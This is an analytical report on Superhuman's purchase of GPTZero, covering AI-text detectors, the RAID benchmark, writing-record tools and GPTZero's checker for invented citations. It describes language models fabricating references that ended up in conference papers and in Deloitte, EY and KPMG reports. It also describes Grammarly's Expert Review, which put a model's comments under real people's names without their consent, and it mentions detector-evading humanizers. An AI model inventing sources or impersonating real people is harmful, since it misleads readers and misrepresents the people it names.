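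Grammarly combines AI detection and AI writing in a feature for paying customers, who can see which passages the detector flagged and have an AI rewriter revise them in one click. Grammarly also encourages writers to use the score to make their text "sound more natural". If the detector wrongly flags a paragraph that a student wrote without help, it can lead the student to accept an AI-worded rewrite, which may score lower.

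Grammarly's separate plagiarism check compares a text with books, articles, web pages and academic papers and reports matching passages. It can catch a paragraph copied from a website but may miss a reworded one. An essay written by a language model may match nothing, which is why schools that once relied on plagiarism checks began looking for AI detectors.

### What Authorship records

Grammarly launched Authorship in August 2024. It keeps a writing record, a log of how a document was written, so it does not have to guess from the finished text whether AI was used.

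The writer has to switch Authorship on in Microsoft Word, Google Docs or Grammarly's own editor. Mills's *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* shows the steps, starting with clicking a thumbprint icon and choosing to track writing activity. The software then records whether each piece of text is typed or pasted. It uses its access to the browser and, with the writer's consent, the clipboard to work out where pasted text came from. If the writer copied a paragraph from a chatbot's page, Authorship can label it as coming from an AI. It also marks passages that Grammarly's AI rephrased and spelling or grammar corrections made by a tool.

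At the end, the writer gets a report with the share of text from each source, the total writing time and the number of sessions, along with a colour-coded copy of the document. A replay shows the text being written from start to finish. Grammarly does not send the report to anyone, so the writer decides whether to share it and, as Mills shows, can leave out the replay.

A teacher can learn a good deal from such a report, but each label has limits:

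| Label | What the software observed | What the teacher still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | The writer entered the text on a keyboard | Whether the writer was copying from a phone or a second screen |
| Copied from an AI or a website | The writer pasted text from a page that the software could identify | Whether the course allowed it |
| Rephrased with Grammarly's AI | The writer accepted a new wording | How much of the original thought survived |
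| Unknown | Text appeared without a source that the software could trace | Whether a person or an AI wrote it |

The "unknown" label can cover both human-written and AI-generated text. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a test in which Authorship classed 92% of an article as typed, 3% as corrected, 2% as copied from a news story and 3% as unknown. The unknown part was the article's first sentence, pasted in from another editor. But Authorship also labels text unknown when Google's Gemini generates a whole document inside Google Docs, because nobody typed or pasted it. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) concluded that unknown text proves nothing either way, and that people reading the report need to understand this.

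The November article also accused Grammarly of disguising AI text with its own rewriting tools. By December the company had changed how Authorship categorises "humanized" text. It was also working on the problem of text generated inside a document, which Plagiarism Today considered much harder.

Authorship is most useful to an honest writer who switched it on early. Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship* likens it to a stronger form of the version history in Google Docs, the kind of log that cleared William Quarterman in 2023. A long record of false starts, deletions and rewritten sentences is hard to reconcile with copying out a finished essay. Smooth typing from start to finish is more ambiguous, since some people plan on paper first. A student who never switched on the tracking has no record, but that isn't evidence of having used AI.

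### What first place on RAID rests on

Superhuman's strongest claim for its own detector is that it ranked first for quality on RAID (Robust AI Detection), which Grammarly announced in a post updated in February 2026. When the company announced the GPTZero deal on 23 June, it described the detector as "highly ranked" in its main announcement and "#1" in a companion post from Superhuman.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built RAID, a public benchmark that lets anyone compare detectors on the same texts, because companies advertised accuracies of 99% or more but rarely tested their detectors on shared data. They gathered about 2,000 human texts in each of eight genres: news, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, book summaries and film reviews. Eleven language models then wrote a counterpart to each text, usually from its title alone. The researchers varied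 how the models picked each next word, because text from a model that always picks the most likely word is easier to detect. They also altered the AI texts in 11 ways that might fool a detector, such as swapping in synonyms or replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

RAID's program sets a separate threshold for each kind of text. For news, it adjusts the threshold until the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human-written stories, then measures the share of AI-written stories that score above it. The average of these shares across all kinds of text is the detector's recall at a 5% false positive rate. RAID also publishes results at a stricter 1% rate.

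The program sets each detector's threshold so that all of them have the same false positive rate. This makes the comparison fair, since no detector can score well by flagging everything. Customers, however, get the threshold the company has chosen. First place on RAID therefore shows that a detector separates the benchmark's human and AI texts well, but not how often the product on sale flags human writing as AI.

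Superhuman's post refers to "more than 670,000 real-world texts". According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the test set starts from 1,600 human texts, 200 of each kind, and 54,400 AI texts. Each of these 56,000 texts has an original and 11 altered versions, which makes 672,000 in total. About 97% of the test is therefore text that the researchers generated. With 200 human texts of each kind, a 1% false positive rate means two texts, so a couple of unusual recipes could shift the threshold for all the recipes.

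None of the eight kinds of text in RAID is a student essay, a job application or an email. Its newest models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023. GPTZero adds that RAID contains only fully human and fully AI texts. That gap is especially serious for Grammarly, because its customers often write a draft themselves and let an AI polish it.

RAID's organisers don't run the detectors either. Under RAID's instructions, a company runs its own detector on the test texts and submits the scores, which an automated program compares with labels the company hasn't seen. The hidden labels make cheating harder, but the procedure can't show whether the company sells the same version it entered.

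The top scores have also moved closer together. In the first results in 2024, GPTZero caught 66.5% of the unaltered AI texts at the 5% setting, while the leader, Originality, caught 85%. GPTZero caught 99.4% of the texts from ChatGPT but only 24.8% of those from MPT, an open model without chat training. In January 2025, nine teams entered a RAID competition, and the best entries from Pangram and the defence contractor Leidos caught 99.3% and 99.4%. Entrants could train on the same models and kinds of text that appeared in the test, so Dugan and colleagues concluded only that detectors can do well on models and subjects they were trained on. Grammarly's own "99% accuracy" on RAID falls in the same range, where tenths of a point can change a detector's rank.

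Other companies claim to lead the same benchmark. GPTZero announced that it was the most accurate detector in North America, catching 95.7% of the unaltered texts at the stricter 1% setting, behind only SpeedAI, a Chinese competitor. In July 2026 Trinka (2026), which sells writing software to academics, claimed first place on scientific abstracts, ahead of Grammarly and GPTZero. These claims can all be true, because the leaderboard ranks detectors on several measures and subsets, and the rankings can change when someone enters a new detector. Grammarly's first place dates from February at the latest, so "highly ranked" was the safer description by June.

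In 2024, Dugan and colleagues warned that detectors would specialise in whatever RAID tests, and that companies would overstate their accuracy again. They also opposed using detectors to punish anyone. Superhuman's post recommends detection for student essays and job candidates' work samples, where a mistaken flag can easily lead to a penalty.

### Expert Review and the lawsuit

In August 2025, Grammarly launched Expert Review, a paid feature in which a language model commented on a customer's draft from the perspective of a "subject matter expert", using a real person's name. The experts included Stephen King, Steven Pinker and Neil deGrasse Tyson, along with much less famous academics, some of them dead, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. None of the people listed appears to have given permission.

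The company at first defended the feature. Superhuman argued that it referred to these experts because their published work was publicly available, and only for educational purposes, according to The Human2AI's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). That argument might justify telling a customer what King has written about adverbs, but it is a weaker defence of advice that King never gave.

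Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who founded the news site The Markup, learned from another journalist's reporting that the feature used her name. On 11 March 2026 she sued Superhuman in a federal court in New York on behalf of herself and others in the same position. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) described the suit as a proposed class action, so a judge must still approve the group before the case can cover all of them. The complaint alleges that the company used hundreds of people's names to sell the feature. Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes Angwin as calling the edits attributed to her "not good" and complaining that they made sentences worse.

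The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* reported that Superhuman withdrew Expert Review as the suit became public and conceded that it "fell short". The withdrawal did not settle whether the company owes anything for the seven months it had sold the feature. BetaKit's 24 June coverage of the GPTZero deal mentioned the suit but no ruling or settlement.

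## 2024 to June 2026: GPTZero adds source checks, writing records and labels on web feeds

After a positive scan, GPTZero advises teachers to test the student's understanding in person or have them write in an editor that tracks changes. However accurate, a score can't show how a student worked, so the company began selling other kinds of evidence, first a writing record and then a tool that checks whether the works in a reference list exist. It also began showing its AI-detection verdict as a badge on other people's social media posts. When it announced the sale in June 2026, GPTZero described a future in which authenticity "isn't a finite verdict".

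### Replay

By May 2024, GPTZero offered a Writing Report on any Google Doc the user could edit. Its main feature, Replay, is a video of the document being written. GPTZero says in its listing on Google's app marketplace that teachers can see a student's revisions, pasted passages and AI text.

With Grammarly's Authorship, the writer has to switch on the recording and then chooses whether to share it. GPTZero advertises its tracking in Google Docs as automatic, so a student who never expected an accusation is more likely to have a record to use in response. Students also lose some privacy, since a teacher with editing rights may be able to see every deleted sentence without asking. Like Authorship, Replay does not detect when someone copies out text by hand.

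### From a reference list to a label

When asked for sources, a language model can produce a well-formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist. In January 2025, GPTZero launched a tool to catch these hallucinated citations, and has called it both Citation Check and Hallucination Check. *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, by Shmatko and Esau, describes the tool's five stages.

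The software first finds the references in a document and splits each one into parts such as authors, title and date. It then sends ordinary references to books and articles on to the search stage. References to the Bible or a famous database have no authors to compare, so they need looser reasoning. The software labels private letters, unpublished manuscripts and "ibid." as "unknown" because it can't check them.

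In the third stage, the software searches GPTZero's database, outside library catalogues and the open web for each work. It ranks the results by how closely they resemble the reference and keeps the best candidates.

Next it compares six details: title, authors, publisher or journal, date, web address and DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give to articles). The software considers meaning as well as spelling, because a title can legitimately vary in wording. The first Harry Potter book has "Philosopher's Stone" in its British title and "Sorcerer's Stone" in its American one, so a reference may use either. But changing "Dragon" to "Golden" in *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* gives a different title.

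Fixed rules then turn the comparison into a label. Authors and title count most, followed by the web address and DOI, and then the publisher and date. If the authors and title match, the rules treat the work as existing, perhaps with "minor issues" such as a wrong year. If either clearly doesn't match, the label is "fake". A reference that fits none of the rules is labeled "unsure".

The user sees the closest source found and a short explanation of the label. GPTZero recommends that a person decide whether a flagged reference is an AI invention or an ordinary mistake. The software can't reliably distinguish the two because it has access only to the finished reference.

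An example from Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, shows the difference:

| Detail | Real reference | With typing errors | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Y. LeCun, Y. Bengio, Geoff Hinton | Samuel LeCun Jackson |
| Title | Deep learning | Deep leaning | Deep learning |
| Journal | Nature | Nature | Science & Nature |
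| Pages | 436–444 | 436–444 | 23–45 |
| Year | 2015 | 2015 | 2021 |

A spell-checker would flag the reference with the misspelled title, which still leads to the right article, rather than the invented one, which has a correct title but an author whose name seems to be built around LeCun's surname. Under GPTZero's rules, the author mismatch is enough to make the invented reference "fake", even though a famous article called "Deep learning" exists. The label therefore covers garbled references to real works as well as references to works that don't exist.

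### How often the checker is wrong

Shmatko and Esau tested the tool on 98 difficult references from GPTZero's earlier investigations. At least two people had examined each reference, and they judged 52 to be fake. The tool flagged 49 of these, a recall of 94.2%. It also wrongly flagged two of the other 46, so 96.1% of its 51 flags were correct.

The second test used 419 references to real works, taken from published, peer-reviewed papers. The tool flagged two as fake, a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company reports the rate as below 1%, but with only two errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

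In its investigation posts, GPTZero promises that its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but in the company's own test the tool missed 3 of 52 fakes. It also correctly classified only 5 of the 11 real references that had minor mistakes.

Even if the tool wrongly flags only 0.5% of genuine references as fake, a paper with 50 genuine references has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

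### Invented references at two AI conferences

GPTZero's first large trial of the tool was on submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. In December 2025, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues reported in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that they had scanned 300 of about 20,000 papers and the tool had flagged 90. People then checked the flags and confirmed at least one invented reference in each of 50 papers.

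Nobody confirmed an invented reference in 40 of the 90 flagged papers. Those 40 made up 16% of the 250 papers without a confirmed invented reference. At that time, the tool flagged any reference it couldn't find online, including genuine but obscure works, and GPTZero acknowledged that this raised the false positive rate.

Three to five reviewers had already read each of the 50 papers, and most had missed the problem. Esau and colleagues warned that some of the papers might otherwise have been accepted. Two papers averaged 8 out of 10 in review, but 45 averaged 4.5 or less, so most would probably have been rejected anyway.

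GPTZero told reporters that it was working with ICLR to check the remaining submissions. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, warned in BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* that a tool with 99% accuracy would wrongly flag 200 of 20,000 papers. But if the 300 papers in the trial were typical, GPTZero's tool would flag about 2,700 papers with no confirmed made-up citations, and people would have to clear them.

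ICLR says it did just that in its 2026 review process. The organisers do not name the reference checker they used, though Tian has said that the conference hired GPTZero. They found that the checker had a "significant false positive rate", flagging, for instance, papers whose authors had translated a foreign title into English. Senior reviewers checked the flags first, then the programme chairs checked every one again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before the conference rejected those confirmed to contain invented references. Authors could appeal.

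The better-known investigation followed in January 2026. It covered 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had accepted for its 2025 meeting. The table in GPTZero's original post lists exactly 100 citations across 51 papers, including 13 in a single paper. However, the post's subtitle can be read as saying 100 papers, and GPTZero later wrote of "100+ accepted NeurIPS papers". The table's heading gives 53 papers, and Goldman (2026) repeated that number in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gave the correct 51.

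Some of the invented citations were easy to spot. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited John Doe and Jane Smith. Others gave the wrong authors for a real paper, which a reviewer could notice only by looking up the paper.

A member of GPTZero's machine-learning team checked every flagged citation, so the company that sells the tool also judged its results. GPTZero published each reference with the reason for rejecting it, so readers can check the decisions themselves. Shmatko and colleagues wrote that they had found hundreds of invented references and published 100 confirmed ones, so the 51 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned, are a minimum.

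The NeurIPS board replied that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate the paper that cites it. Authors might have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. At least one case fits that explanation. Researchers told GPTZero that something had gone wrong when they generated a reference for their paper on automated scientific discovery, and supplied the real one, which had the same first author but a different title. The board also said that it had told reviewers in 2025 to look out for hallucinations.

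### Reports from the big consulting firms

The consultancy investigations brought the tool to a wider public, because the authors were well-known firms that sell advice for a living.

| Report | References | What GPTZero found | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, July 2025 | 141 | 20 probable inventions | Corrected the report and refunded A$98,000 |
| EY Canada, late 2025 | 27 | More than 70% invented, broken or wrongly referenced | Withdrew the report |
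| KPMG, October 2025 | 45 | 5 accurate, 28 altered versions of real sources, 12 too vague to trace | Withdrew the report |

It was Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, not GPTZero, who uncovered the Deloitte case. He noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the university, on a subject outside her field. Rudge told Fortune (2025) that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". The Australian government, which had paid A$440,000 for the report, later identified more than 50 suspect references.

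For *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui ran the original report through the tool afterwards and compared the results with a staff historian's judgement. They report 19 hallucinations in the introduction but list 20 in the table. Those 20 references point to only 13 different works, because Deloitte cited some several times. One of the 13 is a policy brief that the report described as a private copy, so its absence from the web is weak evidence that it was invented.

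The tool also accepted a garbled reference because it found the same words online, in a government document that analysed Deloitte's errors. Any checker that searches the web can make this mistake, because an invented reference appears online once people discuss it there.

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Its Canadian firm told Fortune (2025) much the same about a healthcare report for Newfoundland and Labrador, after The Independent, a local news outlet, found false references in it.

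In 2026 GPTZero built an automated search that finds and scans public reports from large consulting firms. The first result, in May, was *Chasing the Hallucinations*, about EY Canada's 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes. EY's report cited a McKinsey study that does not exist. GPTZero traced the reference to a financial technology blog that had cited the same nonexistent study six months earlier.

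One member of GPTZero's team checked the EY findings by hand. Some verdicts overstate the evidence. GPTZero labelled one article "hallucinated" because its link was broken, though it conceded that the publisher might have removed the article. The company's own definition of a hallucinated citation excludes dead links. The 70% figure, which comes from National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*, combines invented sources with broken links and other errors, so it doesn't show how many sources EY's authors or their software made up.

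EY withdrew the report and told Information Age that it was reviewing how the report came to be published. It also stressed that the report was not client work, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*.

Most of the references in KPMG's report on companies' use of AI agents pointed to real sources but gave a reworded title or the wrong author. The second instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* counted 16 hallucinations under a stricter definition than the one GPTZero uses for academic papers. An in-house expert at GPTZero also checked the 33 traceable sources and judged that 14 did not support the claims they were cited for. In one case, KPMG cited a story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as an example of AI agents, but the agents in the story were human employees.

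Transport for London, the Swiss railways, UBS and the UK's National Health Service confirmed part of this when each told the *Financial Times* that it disputed the report's account of its AI use, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. These denials are stronger evidence than the entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), which repeats GPTZero's count. According to Going Concern, a KPMG spokesperson told reporters that the firm expects its people to check content and verify sources.

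### AI Vision

In February 2026 GPTZero released AI Vision, a browser tool that runs its AI detector on posts as a user scrolls. GPTZero's *We're Launching AI Vision to Catch AI-Generated Content Across Social Platforms* listed LinkedIn, X and Reddit as the first sites. Each post gets one of four labels: Human, AI Detected, AI Polished or Mixed. By October, GPTZero had added Facebook, YouTube, Substack and several other sites, and users could turn the tool on in Gmail and Outlook. Free users get 100 scans an hour.

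AI Vision saves readers from copying text into a detector. It also applies the detector to texts much shorter than an essay, which usually contain less evidence of whether AI wrote them. If its false positive rate were 1%, someone who used all 100 free scans each hour on human-written posts would see an average of one wrong label an hour. The writer might never learn of the label, and so would have no chance to produce a draft or a writing record.

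Tian promoted the tool as a way to see "who writes with AI and who still thinks for themselves". The labels can't show who thinks for themselves, since a post labelled "Human" may repeat another person's opinion.

### Why a false reference is easier to prove

Tian told Goldman that checking references is a different kind of problem from detecting AI text, because the tool tests verifiable facts. Anyone can search for a cited article, and if the tool wrongly flags it, the author can settle the dispute by producing it. Text alone cannot prove who wrote it, so the best available defence against a text detector's false accusation is usually a draft or a log such as Replay's.

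ICLR ran two text detectors on more than 75,000 peer reviews. When both marked a review as entirely AI-written, it only notified the senior reviewer in charge. The organisers considered such detectors "far from perfect". A confirmed false reference, however, was enough to reject a paper.

A false reference proves that the author failed to check a source, which may be all that matters to a journal editor or a consulting client. It doesn't prove that an AI wrote the text, or even the reference, because people also misremember titles and copy errors from one another, as EY's McKinsey citation shows.

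This made the source checker well suited to a buyer that sells AI writing software. Grammarly already had a text detector and a writing record that overlapped with GPTZero's, but neither Grammarly's detector nor its plagiarism check tests whether a cited work exists. A text detector may also count against customers who use Grammarly's writing tools, while a source checker can help them fix a draft before anyone else sees it, whether or not AI helped write it. Cui had made this case to BetaKit six months before the sale, saying "Let's use AI" but hold what it produces "to a higher standard".

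The tool also brought GPTZero customers outside the classroom. Shmatko and Esau name five academic conferences, including ICLR, that use it in their review process. The EY and KPMG investigations got GPTZero coverage in the *Financial Times* in the weeks before Superhuman announced the purchase.

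## June 2026: the agreement, its price and the case for and against it

In their announcement of 23 June, Superhuman and GPTZero explained what would happen to GPTZero's staff and products, but did not give the price, the form of payment or a date for completing the sale.

BetaKit reported that Tian, Cui and GPTZero's 30 employees would all join Superhuman, and The Next Web reported that they would run a team devoted to authenticity. They would add about 2% to Superhuman's headcount, which the company puts at 1,400. GPTZero would stay on sale as a separate product and also become available in Superhuman Go. Superhuman said the Go version would come "soon", with the exact date to follow.

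GPTZero told its daily users that nothing would change for them. It also promised better connections to other software, including the learning management systems colleges use to collect coursework, the applicant tracking systems employers use to sort job applications, and email programs. Customers had reason to want reassurance after Superhuman decided to close Rows. Superhuman was cautious in its companion post, writing that GPTZero "is available as a standalone product today", which does not guarantee that it will remain one.

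### How the companies met, and the "trampoline"

In 2025, GPTZero's founders got to know Alex Shevchenko, a Grammarly co-founder who leads product work at Superhuman. GPTZero says they "bonded over a shared playbook" of product-led growth, as both companies had grown fast because people tried the product and liked it. Through Shevchenko they met Mehrotra, the chief executive.

Mehrotra told them that a large buyer should act as a "trampoline", helping the smaller company grow instead of absorbing it. He had been on the smaller company's side when Grammarly bought Coda. For GPTZero, this help meant more money and expertise and, above all, more places to put its tools.

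Selling to Superhuman's users could greatly increase GPTZero's revenue. In June GPTZero had more than 19 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, or about $1.60 a year per registered user, so most of them probably paid nothing. Superhuman claims 40 million daily users. If one in 100 of them paid $75 a year for GPTZero's tools (both numbers are invented), that would bring in another $30 million a year and double GPTZero's revenue. The real gain could be much smaller, because some of those people already use GPTZero and many others only want their punctuation corrected.

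The Next Web called reach the "honest" reason for the deal. Reach is a better explanation of why GPTZero would sell than of why Superhuman would buy, since Superhuman could already offer its own detector to those 40 million people. But it lacked a checker for invented references, a name that teachers associate with detection, and GPTZero's paying customers. The purchase also removed a competitor, though neither company gave that as a reason.

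### What the price may have been

GPTZero had 32 people, including its founders, and earned roughly $940,000 a year per person, almost twice Superhuman's $500,000. A buyer would pay well for such a business if it expected the subscriptions to last, but less if it thought customers might soon stop trusting AI detectors.

PitchBook, a database of private companies, valued GPTZero at more than $88 million. Such databases often take their figures from a company's last funding round, and GPTZero's was the $10 million it raised in June 2024. If the $88 million dates from then, it was two years old at the time of the sale and reflects what investors paid for about 11% of the company when it was smaller.

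In October Lichtenberg quoted an unnamed source as saying that the deal represented "at least a 10x return" on the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised. If the source was comparing the whole price with the money raised, Superhuman paid at least $135 million. But a return normally means what investors get back, and investors owned only part of GPTZero. If they owned 30% (a hypothetical share) and that stake sold for $135 million, the whole company sold for $450 million.

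| Figure | Implied value of GPTZero | Multiple of ARR | Why it isn't the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $13.5 million | 0.45 | It is what investors put in over two rounds |
| PitchBook's valuation | More than $88 million | 2.9 | It is a database entry, perhaps from 2024 |
| Tenfold return, measured on the whole price | At least $135 million | 4.5 | It is a minimum from an unnamed source |
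| Tenfold return, measured on investors' 30% | At least $450 million | 15 | The 30% is invented |

The source probably didn't mean that every investor made ten times their money. If the 2024 investors bought in at a valuation of $88 million, a tenfold return would require a price of about $880 million, or 29 times ARR. Even Superhuman's $13 billion valuation, set in 2021, is about 19 times its current revenue.

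If Superhuman paid partly in its own shares, the price also depends on what those shares are worth now. For example, $135 million in shares at the old $13 billion valuation would be worth half as much if the company is now worth $6.5 billion. The only safe statement about the price is that $135 million is the lowest figure consistent with the source's account, if the source is right.

### Whether two detectors are better than one

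Superhuman's companion post argues that "two AI detectors are better than one" because each learned from different data and picks up different signals, so the pair gives a more complete picture. The company didn't say what its software would do when the two disagree, and most of the benefit depends on that.

Suppose that two detectors each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that their mistakes are independent. A cautious college might flag an essay only when both detectors call it AI. This would catch 90% × 90% = 81% of AI essays and wrongly flag 1% × 1% = 0.01% of human essays. A college that worries more about missed cases might flag an essay when either detector does. An AI essay then escapes only if both detectors miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so recall rises to 99%. But a human essay must now pass both tests, which happens 99% × 99% = 98.01%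 of the time, so the false positive rate rises to 1.99%.

For 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, the results are:

| Rule | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| Flag if either fires | 99 | 17.9 | 15% |
| Flag only if both fire | 81 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

Compared with a single detector, the either-fires rule catches nine more AI essays but makes nearly nine more false accusations, while the both-fire rule almost eliminates false accusations but misses nine more AI essays. A program that combined the two detectors' scores, instead of their yes-or-no verdicts, might catch more AI essays and also make fewer false accusations. Adding a third such detector can do both. If at least two of the three must flag an essay, recall is 97.2% and the false positive rate is 0.03%. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), a study of AI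 use in news, applied this two-out-of-three rule with GPTZero as one of the detectors to reduce false positives, even though it might flag fewer articles.

All of this assumes independent mistakes. If the detectors tend to fail on the same texts, the chance that both wrongly flag a human text is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each detector's false positive rate and r is the correlation between their mistakes. At r = 0, one detector's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and at r = 1 both make exactly the same ones. The same formula, with the miss rate in place of p, gives the chance that both miss an AI text.

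| Correlation of errors | Either fires: recall | Either fires: false positives | Both fire: recall | Both fire: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.99% | 81% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 96.8% | 1.74% | 83.3% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 1.50% | 85.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |

Requiring both detectors to flag a text reduces false positives much less if their errors are even modestly correlated. At a correlation of 0.25, the false positive rate is 26 times what it would be if the errors were independent, though still only about a quarter of a single detector's.

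In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often two detectors make the same mistakes. Open Pangram was trained on labelled examples, while Binoculars scores how predictable the words are. On 1.77 million English webpages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text, both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages. Independent errors would have produced 5,422, so the simple calculation works well here. On AI text, the detectors' misses were correlated, at 0.27 on RAID and 0.18 on a set of essays and scientific texts.

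The overlap was much greater for two detectors from the same developer. Open Pangram and Pangram's commercial detector had a correlation of 0.43 on RAID and 0.56 on the essays and scientific texts. On RAID, the commercial detector missed 36% of the texts the open one missed, but only 4% of the texts the open one caught.

Different companies developed Grammarly's detector and GPTZero's, which supports Superhuman's case for the acquisition. However, both were trained on labelled examples, so they may have more in common than Open Pangram and Binoculars. Superhuman will now own both detectors. Sharing training data between them could improve each one, but it could also make their mistakes more alike, which would reduce the independence that Superhuman gave as a reason for buying GPTZero.

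The result for webpages may not hold for students either, since the seven detectors in the 2023 study of English-test essays shared many false positives. A second detector also can't help with text that both miss. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram both missed nearly all the AI text in its sample after a humanizer reworded it.

Adding a second, less accurate detector can increase false positives. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. If a detector with a 1% rate is combined with one with a 20% rate, and a text is flagged when either detector flags it, almost 21% of human-written texts would be flagged, assuming the detectors' errors are independent.

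Even two good detectors will disagree fairly often. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* compared the verdicts of Open Pangram and a commercial Pangram model on 62,370 webpages. The verdicts matched on 96% of the pages and conflicted on about 2,500, although both models came from the same company. Because both rated most pages human, they would have matched on about 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. A teacher can treat a contradiction as a sign of doubt if Superhuman Go shows both detectors' verdicts, but if it shows only the more alarming one, the second detector will mostly add accusations.

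Superhuman also says that its knowledge of how 40 million people write will improve detection. Examples of ordinary human writing would be useful, but Grammarly users often accept its suggestions, so Superhuman would first have to separate what they typed from what its software supplied.

### Whether AI writes half of the internet

Both companies argued for the need for detection by citing a 50% figure. GPTZero wrote that "50% of content on the internet" is AI-generated, and Superhuman's companion post made it "half of the internet". In the press release, they more carefully applied the figure to articles. It comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get found in search engines and chatbots. GPTZero supplied one of the study's detectors and calls the study a partnership in *How Much of the Web is Being Written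 by AI?*

Graphite drew 55,400 web addresses at random from Common Crawl, a large public archive of webpages. It kept only English pages of at least 100 words, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, that its own software classified as articles or listicles. It then ran each page through Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero and averaged the three results.

The detectors give different kinds of results, so Graphite used a separate rule for each to decide which articles were "primarily AI-generated". With Copyleaks, it counted an article if the AI portion was larger than the human portion. With Pangram, it counted AI-assisted text towards the AI portion. GPTZero gives one verdict per article, and Graphite counted both "AI" and "mixed". This may overcount AI articles, since a mixed article may be largely human-written, but GPTZero rated only 6.4% of the articles "mixed".

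To check for false positives, Graphite looked at 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and Copyleaks each wrongly flagged about 1.8% of them and GPTZero 1.36%. It also had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, of which the detectors missed between 0.07% and 1.97% on average. With these rates, anyone can correct the headline figure:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

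For the first quarter of 2026, the detectors flagged an average of 49.9% of articles as AI-written. Correcting for their average false positive rate of 1.7% and average recall of 98.9% gives 49.6%. Detector errors of this size hardly change the estimate when about half the articles are AI-written. The correction can't account for AI drafts that people had edited, because Graphite didn't test how well the detectors handle them.

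Graphite's study found a false positive rate of 1.36% for GPTZero, yet the press release that relies on the study advertises a rate below 1%. Both figures can be true, since Graphite tested web articles and counted "mixed" verdicts as flags, but a customer who reads "below 1%" would not expect a higher figure from a study the companies chose to cite.

Graphite's 50% figure covers only newly published articles. It leaves out old pages, shops, forums, government forms and much writing in other languages. Suppose a web of 100 human-written pages gains 20 new pages a year, half of them written by AI. AI's share of new pages would be 50% every year, but its share of all pages would be 8% after one year (10 of 120) and 19% after three (30 of 160).

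Later measurements fit this pattern. In Pew Research Center's sample of 10,000 English webpages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15% of webpages carry a date. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of webpages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their estimate was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

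Pew's 10% is far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages, even though both teams relied mainly on Open Pangram. They set different thresholds and extracted page text differently, and only Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors. An AI share for "the internet" depends heavily on such choices. Superhuman couldn't have known either result in June, but it did know that Graphite's 50% was a share of articles.

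Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) noted that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, and that their articles are presumably human-written. If so, the human share of new articles is higher than Graphite's figure.

In its companion post, Superhuman says "the same Graphite study" found that people wrote 86% of the articles that appear in Google Search. The figure comes from a separate Graphite study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*. Graphite searched for 31,493 keywords and collected the English articles on the first two pages of results in June 2025, a year before the deal. A detector from another company, Surfer, scored each article in 500-word pieces, and Graphite labelled the article as human-written or AI-generated according to which kind of text made up more than half of it.

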